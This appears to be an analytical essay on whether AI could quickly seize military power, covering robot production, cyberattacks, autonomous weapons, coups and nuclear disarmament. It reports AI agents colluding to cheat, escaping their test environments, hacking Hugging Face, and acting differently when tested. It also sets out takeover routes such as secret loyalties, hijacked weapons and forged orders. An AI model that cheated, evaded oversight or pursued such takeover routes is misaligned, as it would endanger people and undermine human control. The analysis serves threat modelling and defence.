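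Much of the work of building the atomic bomb lay outside physics. Scientists discovered fission in late 1938, and the first test took place in July 1945. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which history runs ten times as fast, which would shrink that interval to around 200 days. But most of the Manhattan Project's money went to enormous plants to enrich uranium and make plutonium. Better physicists might have avoided some dead ends, but they would still have needed the plants.

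New materials can take years to produce at scale even when the chemistry is understood. During the Second World War, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, despite urgent demand and huge government funding (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI).

Building factories adds a further delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to making trial cars in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take about 6 to 9 months if money is no constraint, but that a new factory in most Western countries would take two years or more. Much of the work is installing precision machines and getting them to run properly. Converting an existing American car plant might take 6 to 10 months.

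The factory then needs time to produce a useful quantity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chipmakers can start producing a new design within weeks, but need about a year to make as many chips as already exist.

An attacker in a hurry could skip some testing, as the United States did with the B-29. That may be acceptable for a bomber in a long war, when a country can survive losing some aircraft and fix the rest. It is much riskier for an attacker who gets only one chance to surprise an opponent.

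### When robots build robots

These delays would matter less if the number of robots and factories could grow very quickly. In an industrial explosion, robots build factories that produce more robots, which build more factories.

Economies grow slowly today partly because nobody can manufacture workers. A company that builds a second factory has to find people to run it. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AGI would remove this limit, because an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in about six weeks.

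Binder calculated how fast an economy could grow with robots in place of workers, using American government tables from 2017 that list what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation used the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output. Binder found that output could double about once a year.

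Including construction time, the doubling time is more than a year but well under two. If people consumed half the output, it would be 20 months. If the economy stopped burning fossil fuels, it would be closer to two years than one. Binder assumes no new technology, so a superintelligence could probably shorten the doubling time.

To see how much the doubling time matters, suppose someone starts with 10,000 robots and wants 10 million. That thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

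| Time to double | Where the figure comes from | Time to reach 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Invented, as a very fast case | 20 months |
| 6 months | Recent growth in the output of humanoid robots | 5 years |
| 1 year | Binder's main estimate | 10 years |
| 20 months | Binder's estimate if people consume half the output | Almost 17 years |

No country has come close to doubling its whole industry in two months. During the Second World War, American output of tanks and synthetic rubber grew about 4.5-fold a year, doubling every five or six months. But the country did this by taking factories, workers and materials from other industries, which is easier than doubling every industry at once.

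The doubling time could also shrink as AI improved the robots. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, all ten would take about six and a half years. To finish in 20 months, each doubling would have to take 60% less time than the one before, and the final one would take about two hours. A very fast industrial explosion therefore has to start faster than Binder's pace, because later improvements can't make up the time.

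### How many robots there are now

The example assumes that robots build all the new robots, but existing factories could build the first few million. Denain and Rivière estimated how many the world made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
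| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The fast growth in humanoid robots is a poor guide to the future, because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Few of today's humanoids can do much useful work.

Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots became far more useful and demand for them shot up at the end of 2027. The main obstacle for humanoids is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and world supply would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Chinese manufacturers could expand that supply a lot, since reducers are much easier to make than computer chips.

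They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. For drones, 100 to 200 million a year seems achievable. Drone production can grow sooner because it doesn't need specially built factories. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops, and world output of small drones flown by video link passed 2 million a year.

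These estimates assume that people manage the work. A superintelligence might design a robot that needs fewer reducers, or find spare factory capacity that people had overlooked. The estimates also leave out robots that help build other robots, which would matter more once there were many robots.

Binder reaches a similar result when he models the early years. He expects robot production to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AGI. But the economy's first doubling would take several years, because it has few of the machines needed to make robots and electricity generation alone would take about four years to double. His estimate of annual doubling applies to an economy that is already automated.

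One objection to Binder is that some jobs will always need people. He replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, they could move to those tasks from all the others, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That works if most people can do the remaining tasks, but the limit would come sooner if those tasks need a few thousand specialists, such as the engineers who keep the most advanced chip factories running.

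Politics could slow things down more than any of this, but a country that banned the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times the production of its rival. That country could also build and use weapons with far fewer people, so a small country might outgun a large one.

### Which attacks would have to wait for factories

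An AI needs no new hardware to break into networks, forge orders, deceive officials or plan operations for existing forces. Only these effects could plausibly follow within weeks of superintelligence.

Some attacks need only a few new physical objects, such as a device to sabotage a particular site. An AI could pay a laboratory or workshop to make them, so the delay would depend mostly on how many rounds of testing the objects needed. The delay might be months if the AI could learn a lot from each test.

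Other plans need huge quantities of hardware. These include Aschenbrenner's millions of tiny drones and thousands of interceptors for every missile, a robot army large enough to occupy a country, Steckler's route of building an arsenal, and a network of new sensors for finding submarines across an ocean. According to the published estimates, these would take at least two or three years from the start of a serious effort. A much faster build-up would need construction methods that nobody has yet demonstrated.

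How quickly an arsenal could be built also depends heavily on who is building it. The American or Chinese government could convert car plants, seize supplies of parts and hide the work inside an ordinary rearmament programme. A rogue AI would have to buy or steal the plants and parts, or win over a government that had them. An AI that wanted a large arsenal quickly would therefore have a strong reason to work through a government, as both AIs do in *AI 2027*.

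Robot production won't immediately show whether the fast or the slow view is right. An ordinary year for robot factories would be consistent with the fast view, because on that view software improves first. If robot output and factory building increased greatly while AI still needed human scientists, that would favour the slow view.

A better early test is to give each new model a physical job that nobody has trained it for, such as running an unfamiliar workshop or improving a drone's motor. Researchers could count how many attempts and hours of real practice it needs, and compare that with a human apprentice. If the amount of practice needed falls quickly as AI research speeds up, Christiano and Davidson are probably right that skill gained in a data centre carries over. If companies still have to build a new set of training tasks for every job, Reed is probably right.

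The laundry-folding robots that Erdil predicted to Patel would be a less useful test, because a company could build them by training on many examples of laundry folding.

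## Whether an AI could disable, take over or talk down existing forces

Without building any weapons, a superintelligence could break into computer networks, turn weapons already under AI control against their owners, or get commanders to surrender. These methods matter most if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and somebody tries to use it within weeks.

### What AI can already do to computers

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. Critical is the top level in the company's safety policy. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets given only a general goal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). All of OpenAI's earlier models had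 been at least one level lower. The company paused some work on Astra while it improved security and ran more tests.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the threshold, given the right tools and access. The need for access matters for armed forces because a weapon with no outside connections is hard to reach.

The same summer, AI agents attacked a real company without being asked to. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software, the models broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face to get the answers. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the findings of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents, each in its own test environment, used a message board to work together on cheating, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI missed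 several chances to notice, the first in late May.

Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models had attacked it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe activity of this kind the company has found from its models.

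The incident is good evidence that hundreds of agents can cooperate on an attack for some time before anyone realises what is happening. It is weak evidence about what agents could do to an army, because Hugging Face has to be online to do business, and the agents wanted test answers, which they could take without having to keep control of anything.

According to Constantin, OpenAI's agents, running with deliberately lowered safeguards, escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Gibbs reported that Christiano, in his Toronto lectures, said AI systems can detect when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want. A model that seems safe in a test could therefore be more dangerous in use.

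An AI that could break the cryptography protecting military networks would have another way to get into them. Cryptography keeps an army's messages secret and proves who sent them. An enemy who can read the messages can learn where forces are, and one who can also fake the sender's identity can give those forces orders. The United States already has newer standards meant to withstand attack by quantum computers. But to replace its older cryptography, a military would have to find every radio, satellite terminal and weapon that uses it, and some of that equipment is decades old.

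*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If that happened, generals would need to find out how much of their equipment still worked.

### How much of an army a computer attack can reach

Steckler answers that nearly all of it would still work, because people operate it, guard it and keep it off the internet. Official tests of newer weapons are less reassuring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the tests the Pentagon ran on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) says the testers routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly every weapon system under development. In one case, two testers got into a system within an hour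 and had full control of it within a day. Some officials responsible for the weapons dismissed the results as unrealistic.

Steckler and the GAO mostly describe different things. Steckler had in mind an attacker trying to reach an ordinary army unit's helicopters, trucks and rifles through the internet. The GAO looked at new, heavily computerised weapons, which can exchange data with other military equipment even when they are off the internet. The tests are old, and the Pentagon may have fixed many of the flaws. But the attackers were small human teams, and Astra would be a much harder test.

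How long the damage lasts matters as much as how far it spreads. Suppose an attack makes 60% of an air force's planes unusable, and crews repair a fifth of the planes still broken each day. About 20% are still unusable after five days, and about 6% after ten. A country with an invasion force waiting at the border could do a lot in those five days, but an AI with no forces of its own would have to keep attacking. If it disabled a tenth of the working planes each day and repairs continued at the same rate, the share out of action would level off at about a third. That would be very bad in a war, but it would leave two-thirds of the planes able to fly.

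The outcome therefore depends on whether the attacker can find new flaws faster than the defender can repair the damage. A superintelligence might do this easily against computerised weapons, but there would be little for it to hack in a rifle.

### Needing Claude for protection from Claude

Defenders can use AI too, and Ajeya Cotra thinks they will have to. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that AI now finds flaws in important software so quickly that developers need AI to find and fix them in time. She expects the same in other fields, where auditors may need AI to catch AI-run fraud and police may need drones to stop other people's drones.

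The more worrying part of Cotra's argument depends on a fast takeoff. For the past couple of years, the leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another. If AI makes research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. The leader's AI might then be so far ahead that neither human institutions nor any rival's AI could defend against it. In that case, Cotra says, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Governments would have to buy protection from the company that posed the greatest threat to them.

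The company could sell its AI to the army and the police, which would then depend on it. Cotra says that if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, this would be like having foreign double agents run the entire US government. The company could instead keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons, but it would still have to build them.

The first step of this argument already looks right. In November, OpenAI launched a model for security teams that finds exploitable flaws, develops fixes and is trained to stay within the limits its users set (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). Anyone who uses such a model to repair a military network is trusting it a good deal, even if it has no access to weapons.

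Defenders may not need the very best AI. They have the source code for much of their own software, they can look for flaws before an attacker does, and they can disconnect systems. These advantages might let a government with the second-best AI hold out against the best one. Cotra's calculation also assumes that the lead stays at three months. Kokotajlo showed, in correcting his own argument, that rivals can catch up sooner when everyone speeds up, and Google DeepMind caught up in 2026.

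Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would check both. The first rule is a sensible way to stop one company from having the best AI to itself. But if the AI is disloyal to everybody, including the company that made it, selling it widely puts it in more places.

### Putting AI in charge of the weapons

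A disloyal AI wouldn't have to hack anything if the military had already given it control of its weapons. *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about this kind of takeover, and Steckler cites it as a summary of how people in AI safety imagine it happening. In this scenario, competition with other countries pushes the military to hand over its drones and other weapons to AI.

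*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains why an army of perfectly obedient machines would be easier to take over than today's armies. Soldiers usually follow orders, but they can question one that makes no sense, delay a reckless one, and refuse one that is plainly illegal. A bad order from the top therefore needs the cooperation of many people, whereas the machines would pass it straight down.

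The US Air Force is already working on drones that fly alongside a crewed fighter and follow its pilot's instructions. In older formations, each of the other aircraft had a human pilot who could object. Torges describes how the next layer of command could also be automated, with a lead drone receiving a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in one area, and directing the rest of the swarm itself. If this continued up the whole chain of command, one person would command an army of machines, and anyone who hacked, bribed or replaced that person would control the army.

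The number of separate controllers greatly affects an attacker's chance of success. In this made-up example, each controller has an equal share of the force, and the attacker has a 10% chance of capturing each one and needs more than half of them.

| Separate controllers | Chance of capturing more than half |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

The protection disappears if the controllers share a weakness. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all nine run software with the same hidden flaw. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 0.09% to just over 5%, and adding more controllers of the same kind won't bring it below 5%. An army that buys all its AI from one company has this problem even if it has hundreds of commanders. If the company's training made its AI disloyal, that would also be a shared flaw.

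Torges recommends borrowing three safeguards from nuclear command, which has long had to deal with a few people controlling overwhelming force. Weapons should act only on orders that are provably genuine, no single controller should be able to control too much of the force, and someone should be able to check orders from the very top. He expects militaries to adopt the first two willingly, because they protect the commander's control. Militaries are more likely to resist the third, because it limits the commander's power.

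### How far armies have got with AI

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but almost all of them still depend on people. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned systems a year, and every one needs at least one human pilot, according to Steckler's August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Many need a whole crew. The head of one Ukrainian company working on drone autonomy called the state of swarming "overstated".

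AI mostly helps drones with navigation and the last part of their flight. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. However, a program that only recognises objects and steers towards them has no political goals.

Steckler groups the obstacles to wider use under eight headings: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. Some of the technical problems are severe. The best object-recognition systems do about 30% worse on the small computers a drone can carry than in the laboratory. Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, and nobody has comparable data for a battlefield. US Marines once got past an AI camera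 by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

The study is well researched, but its author is also the main sceptic about military takeovers, so it isn't independent support for his view. It is also less relevant to a superintelligence, which might solve several of the technical problems quickly. The problems of culture, bureaucracy and industry would take longer to solve, though Steckler himself thinks a major war would weaken many of them.

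Jamming both weakens and strengthens the argument that an AI could take over weapons. A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, because an enemy can't jam a cable. The cable also makes these drones hard for a distant AI to take over. But jamming also gives armies a strong reason to build drones that need no pilot. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, tells the US military to presume that connections will be poor or nonexistent in most of its future operations. A central AI couldn't steer weapons it couldn't contact, but if the weapons carried their own AI, whoever trained it would have settled how they behave before the battle began.

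Militaries have adopted AI much faster for office work than for weapons. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its language-model platform, only 54 days after the order to build it. Roughly six months later, the platform had 1.7 million users, more than 42% of the defence workforce, and they had built 100,000 custom agents, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026). That is very quick for the Pentagon. But the user count includes anyone who uses a chatbot to shorten a memo, so it is a poor measure of how much the military depends on AI. Kane and Chaudhry warned in War on the Rocks that adoption will stay confined to a handful of offices unless the Pentagon builds up its policies, staff and infrastructure.

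The military's dependence on AI is clearest in choosing targets. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before AI, 1,000 with image-recognition software, and 5,000 once Claude was added.

Suppose 100 officers each spend ten hours a day checking targets. They can spend an hour on each target if there are 1,000 a day, but only 12 minutes if there are 5,000. They still approve every strike, but they know much less about each one. An army could lose a good deal of control this way without deciding to give it up.

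China has also unveiled a system that helps commanders choose targets and allocate aircraft for mass air strikes, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that over the next few years militaries will use AI agents for everything from supply and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Even an agent that only orders spare parts could ground many helicopters by ordering the wrong ones.

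The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. It aims to have the command working by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). This suggests that the military takes autonomy seriously, and the command may speed up buying and training, but creating it doesn't in itself add any drones. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks it might, the command will barely have opened. In the longer run, its effect on safety will depend on whether it spreads control of the drones among many commanders and suppliers or concentrates it in a few.

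### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East circulated within the US military. It claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI, according to four anonymous CNN sources cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation to intercept the ship, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

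This is better evidence about deception than about autonomous weapons, since people made every decision. A false report nearly led one nuclear power to board another's ship, even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. A capable AI trying to deceive people might choose a story that was harder to check.

But somebody did check, and the operation didn't happen. The report also pushed the military towards something it was ready to do during a war. Persuading the same officers to disarm would be much harder, and they would presumably look more closely at any report calling for it.

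### Taking a country without fighting its army

People have often taken over countries without defeating the army. In Libya in 1969, about 70 young officers and soldiers, most of them from the army's Signal Corps, overthrew the king in a few hours. The rest of the army didn't fight them, and many units quickly joined them. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups often depend on what officers expect one another to do. Most officers want to avoid a civil war, so they tend to join whichever side looks likely to win, which means a small group can succeed by convincing everybody that it has already won.

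*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that AI could make such groups even smaller. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to help. AI could replace them with machines that obey only one person.

They also worry that the head of an AI company could have its AI build the next generation to be secretly loyal to them, and that each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next. These systems might pass the military's security tests and take part in a coup years later. A few people might also keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until they were strong enough to act.

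They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies. A president or general starts with legal authority and subordinates used to obeying, which a rogue AI would lack. So the history of coups is better evidence about people who use AI to seize power than about an AI acting alone. An AI could recruit a general as a front, but the general would have ambitions too and might end up in charge.

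Parts of the argument rely on robot soldiers, which, like the robots in the killer-robot story, don't exist yet. AI-assisted planning and secret loyalties in office software could matter much sooner. But until machines replace the troops, the plotters still need some human soldiers to help and most of the others not to intervene.

### Confusion can help either side

Christiano warns that if a government tried to shut down an AI, the public might not know whom to blame. If officers were equally unsure, they might wait, as many officers have done during coups.

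The outcome of a coup can depend heavily on whether a message gets through, as it did in Spain in 1981. About 200 armed Civil Guards stormed parliament and held its members hostage, and the plotters hoped the army would join them. King Juan Carlos telephoned the regional commanders, then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to defend the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day. An AI that controlled the telephones and television might have blocked the king's message, or broadcast a fake video of him giving the opposite order.

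But confusion also makes an AI's impersonation of a king less useful. Once officers know that AI can imitate anyone, they may ignore every broadcast, including the one telling them to surrender. An officer who has no orders he trusts will probably keep his weapons and stay where he is.

How much an attacker gains from confusing an army depends on whether it needs the army to do nothing or to cooperate. An AI that was copying itself to more computers would gain from every day of delay, and a small group holding the capital might too. An attacker that needed commanders to hand over their bases would gain much less, because the confused commanders would still have their weapons.

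### Why it is hard to talk an army down

AI could become extremely persuasive. Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, considers the possibility that AI will produce propaganda that convinces us of virtually anything. Davidson and colleagues list persuasion among the superhuman skills that a small group might keep for itself. But Weisiger doubts that any message could make soldiers act against their core interests.

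An AI could give officers false facts, which might affect their decisions without changing their loyalties or opinions. The report about the Chinese ship, for example, didn't have to make anyone dislike China.

Getting an officer to stand down would be much harder than changing someone's mind about economic policy, because an officer who surrenders a base risks prison and perhaps the lives of the people under him. He can also talk to his deputy, ring another unit or insist on a second confirmation, so the AI might have to fool several people at once.

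An AI's chance of success also depends heavily on how many people it needs to persuade. Suppose it has a 50% chance of persuading each of ten commanders to stand down, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten agree is about 0.1%. If it instead needs only one of the ten to turn traitor, and has just a 5% chance with each, the chance that it recruits at least one is about 40%. Even a very persuasive AI could therefore find it much easier to recruit a traitor than to get an army to stand down.

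The commanders would influence one another's decisions, which could help the attacker. If the first few stood down, the others might think the fight was lost and do the same, as officers have in successful coups.

### Which route has the most evidence behind it

The evidence is strongest for disabling forces through their computers. AI can already break into many well-protected systems, and human testers have taken control of weapons under development. This suggests that AI could cause serious disruption for days or weeks, which could be decisive if another army were ready to attack, but the evidence doesn't support a lasting shutdown of a whole military. A lasting shutdown would be more plausible if, in official tests, AI took control of weapons already in service and kept finding new ways into them as their crews made repairs. It would be less plausible if those weapons withstood attacks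 by the best models, and if armed forces replaced their older cryptography within a year or two.

The second-ranked route is deceiving or winning over commanders. Small groups of people have taken over countries this way, and false intelligence has brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship. But nobody has shown that an AI can make an army stand down. Militaries could test this in exercises by sending officers forged orders and faked broadcasts without telling them which messages were false. This route should rank higher if many officers obeyed without checking, but it would look much weaker if they routinely confirmed surprising orders through a separate channel.

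Taking over an army's own weapons is the route with the least evidence behind it for now, because people still fly the drones and crew nearly everything else. It could also change the most over the next ten years. The warning signs would be large numbers of weapons that fight without a pilot, general-purpose AI directing them, and a single company's models running a decisive share of the force. Several independent suppliers, strict limits on how many weapons any one system could command, and reliable tests for hidden loyalties in the models would each make a takeover less likely. Together they could make it hard even in an army with thousands of autonomous drones.

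## Whether nuclear forces could be disarmed

Nuclear forces would be the hardest to disarm, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities. One missile submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. An attacker that sank eleven of twelve submarines could still lose most of its big cities to the twelfth.

The problem depends a lot on who is attacking. A government using AI against a rival already has warheads, satellites and a navy, and may need to disarm only one main enemy, but it could lose cities in retaliation. An AI acting against all states would face nine nuclear-armed countries and start with no weapons, though it might have much less to lose from retaliation. Nearly all the published analysis is about attacks by governments.

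### What an attacker would have to deal with

| Part of the force | How it survives | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Heavy armour, and missiles that can leave within minutes | Hit each silo almost directly before its missile launches |
| Mobile launchers | They move and hide | Find every launcher and strike before it moves again |
| Submarines | They stay under water for months | Track and sink every one on patrol at about the same time |
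| Bombers | Crews can get them into the air at short notice | Destroy them on the ground or shoot them down |
| Command links | Many separate routes, deep bunkers and airborne command posts | Cut every route, and stop forces acting on orders they already hold |

The United States can launch nuclear weapons from silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China can use all three and also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain has only submarines.

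An attacker would have to carry out almost every part of a disarming attack at once, since any warning gives the other side time to launch. A government could use its own nuclear missiles for much of the attack. An AI with no missiles would have to rely on sabotage, or first get control of some country's forces.

### How reliable the attack would have to be

Suppose a country has twelve missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all twelve is:

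0.99¹² = 0.886, or about 89%

To have a 90% chance overall, the attacker would need about a 99.1% chance against each submarine. The table shows how quickly the overall odds fall when the attacker is slightly less reliable.

| Chance against each submarine | Chance of getting all 12 | Chance of getting all 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 66% |
| 95% | 54% | 81% |
| 99% | 89% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 99.6% |

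The last column matters because most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea in peacetime. Britain usually has just one on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only that one and hit the others in port.

The outcomes may not be independent, though. Suppose the attacker has a 90% chance of getting each submarine, but only because there is a 90% chance that it has broken the communications code the whole fleet uses. It will then get either all twelve submarines or none, and its chance of getting all twelve is 90% instead of 28%.

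A weakness shared across the attacker's sensors would instead limit its chance of success. If there is a 5% chance that the defender has secretly learned to fool the sensors, the attacker's overall chance of success can't exceed 95%, however well the sensors perform otherwise. The attacker might not discover the problem until the missiles were on their way.

### How silos became easier to destroy

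Nuclear forces had begun to get easier to find and destroy well before modern AI, as the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Countries protect their nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having a lot of them. They argued that accurate missiles had made hardening less effective, better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and cuts to arsenals since the Cold War had left fewer targets.

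*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center summary, gives figures for accuracy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. An attack on 200 silos with one warhead each would have left about 182 intact in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. With three warheads per silo, the 2017 attacker would have an 82% chance of destroying all 200, if each warhead's success were independent of the others.

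That is a huge change, but it affects only missiles still in their silos when the warheads arrive. Planners have known for decades that silos are vulnerable, which is one reason they put so many weapons on submarines and trucks.

The evidence on hidden weapons is more mixed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, but the United States has since gained much better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Lieber and Press also point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Still, they think powerful countries can keep their forces safe, and expect mainly weaker countries with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

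### Why Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the best-known case that AI won't end nuclear deterrence. They argued it one kind of weapon at a time in a November 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

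An attacker looking for nuclear-armed submarines has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. An AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes. The defender could respond with jamming or with decoys that play recordings of a submarine.

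Most specialists agree with them about submarines. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) argues that new sensors will do more to protect missile submarines than to threaten them. Russia and China keep theirs close to home, where they can lay their own sensors and mines and attack anyone searching for them. Stefanick expects submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, would improve detection, and that the improvement would be gradual.

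But Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, that hiding submarines from future sensors may prove impossible. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese articles claiming that a new detection system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%, but reports doubts about this claim because such a system would need many layers of connected sensors.

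A tenfold speed-up in research, like the one Pruet and colleagues imagined for submarine detection, would undermine any forecast based on how slowly sensors have improved. It would weaken Stefanick's arguments about background noise and geography less, because a superintelligence would still have to listen through the same noisy water.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think mobile launchers are more exposed. AI is good at tasks like finding a truck in millions of satellite images, and armies have paraded these launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train on. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, dummy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's.

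An attacker could also try to cut the links between leaders and their weapons. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to help with this, and the hardest to assess. American nuclear command uses more than 150 systems, and some countries' bunkers are 700 metres underground. A cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough to help the rest of a strike, but the attacker couldn't rehearse it on the real networks without seeming to start a war.

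Even cutting every command link might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure a retaliatory strike even if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

Finally, somebody has to decide to attack. Winter-Levy says an attacker would need to be close to 100% certain. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling a president that an AI has located every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe it without a full test, then act on it by launching hundreds or thousands of warheads. If there were a 5% chance that one submarine survived and killed 20 million people in the attacker's country, the expected toll among the attacker's own citizens alone would be a million deaths.

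It is debatable how much certainty a leader would demand before attacking. Many academics think that destroying 90% of a rival's weapons is pointless if the remaining 10% can still devastate the attacker. American policy has long reflected the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who holds that view and already expects a nuclear war might accept odds that nobody would accept in peacetime.

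I find their case convincing for AI that improves at a pace rivals can follow.

 They are much less sure about a very fast takeoff, which they say could change the answer.

### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike practical by the mid-2030s. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026), he argues that the obstacles to such a strike remain because overcoming them costs too much, not because it is physically impossible.

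His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other side pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence could afford to keep building them.

Pimpale expects large savings because so much aerospace work is desk work. At two American rocket companies, research and development made up 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22%. The rest went to producing and launching the rockets.

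These figures fall short of the savings Pimpale's argument needs. Even if AI made research, administration and sales free, the companies would still pay 31 to 51% of their present costs, so rockets would be only two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. But his interceptor example needs a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

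He thinks that with cheaper hardware, the leading country could launch many radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, then follow them with underwater drones. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to strike.

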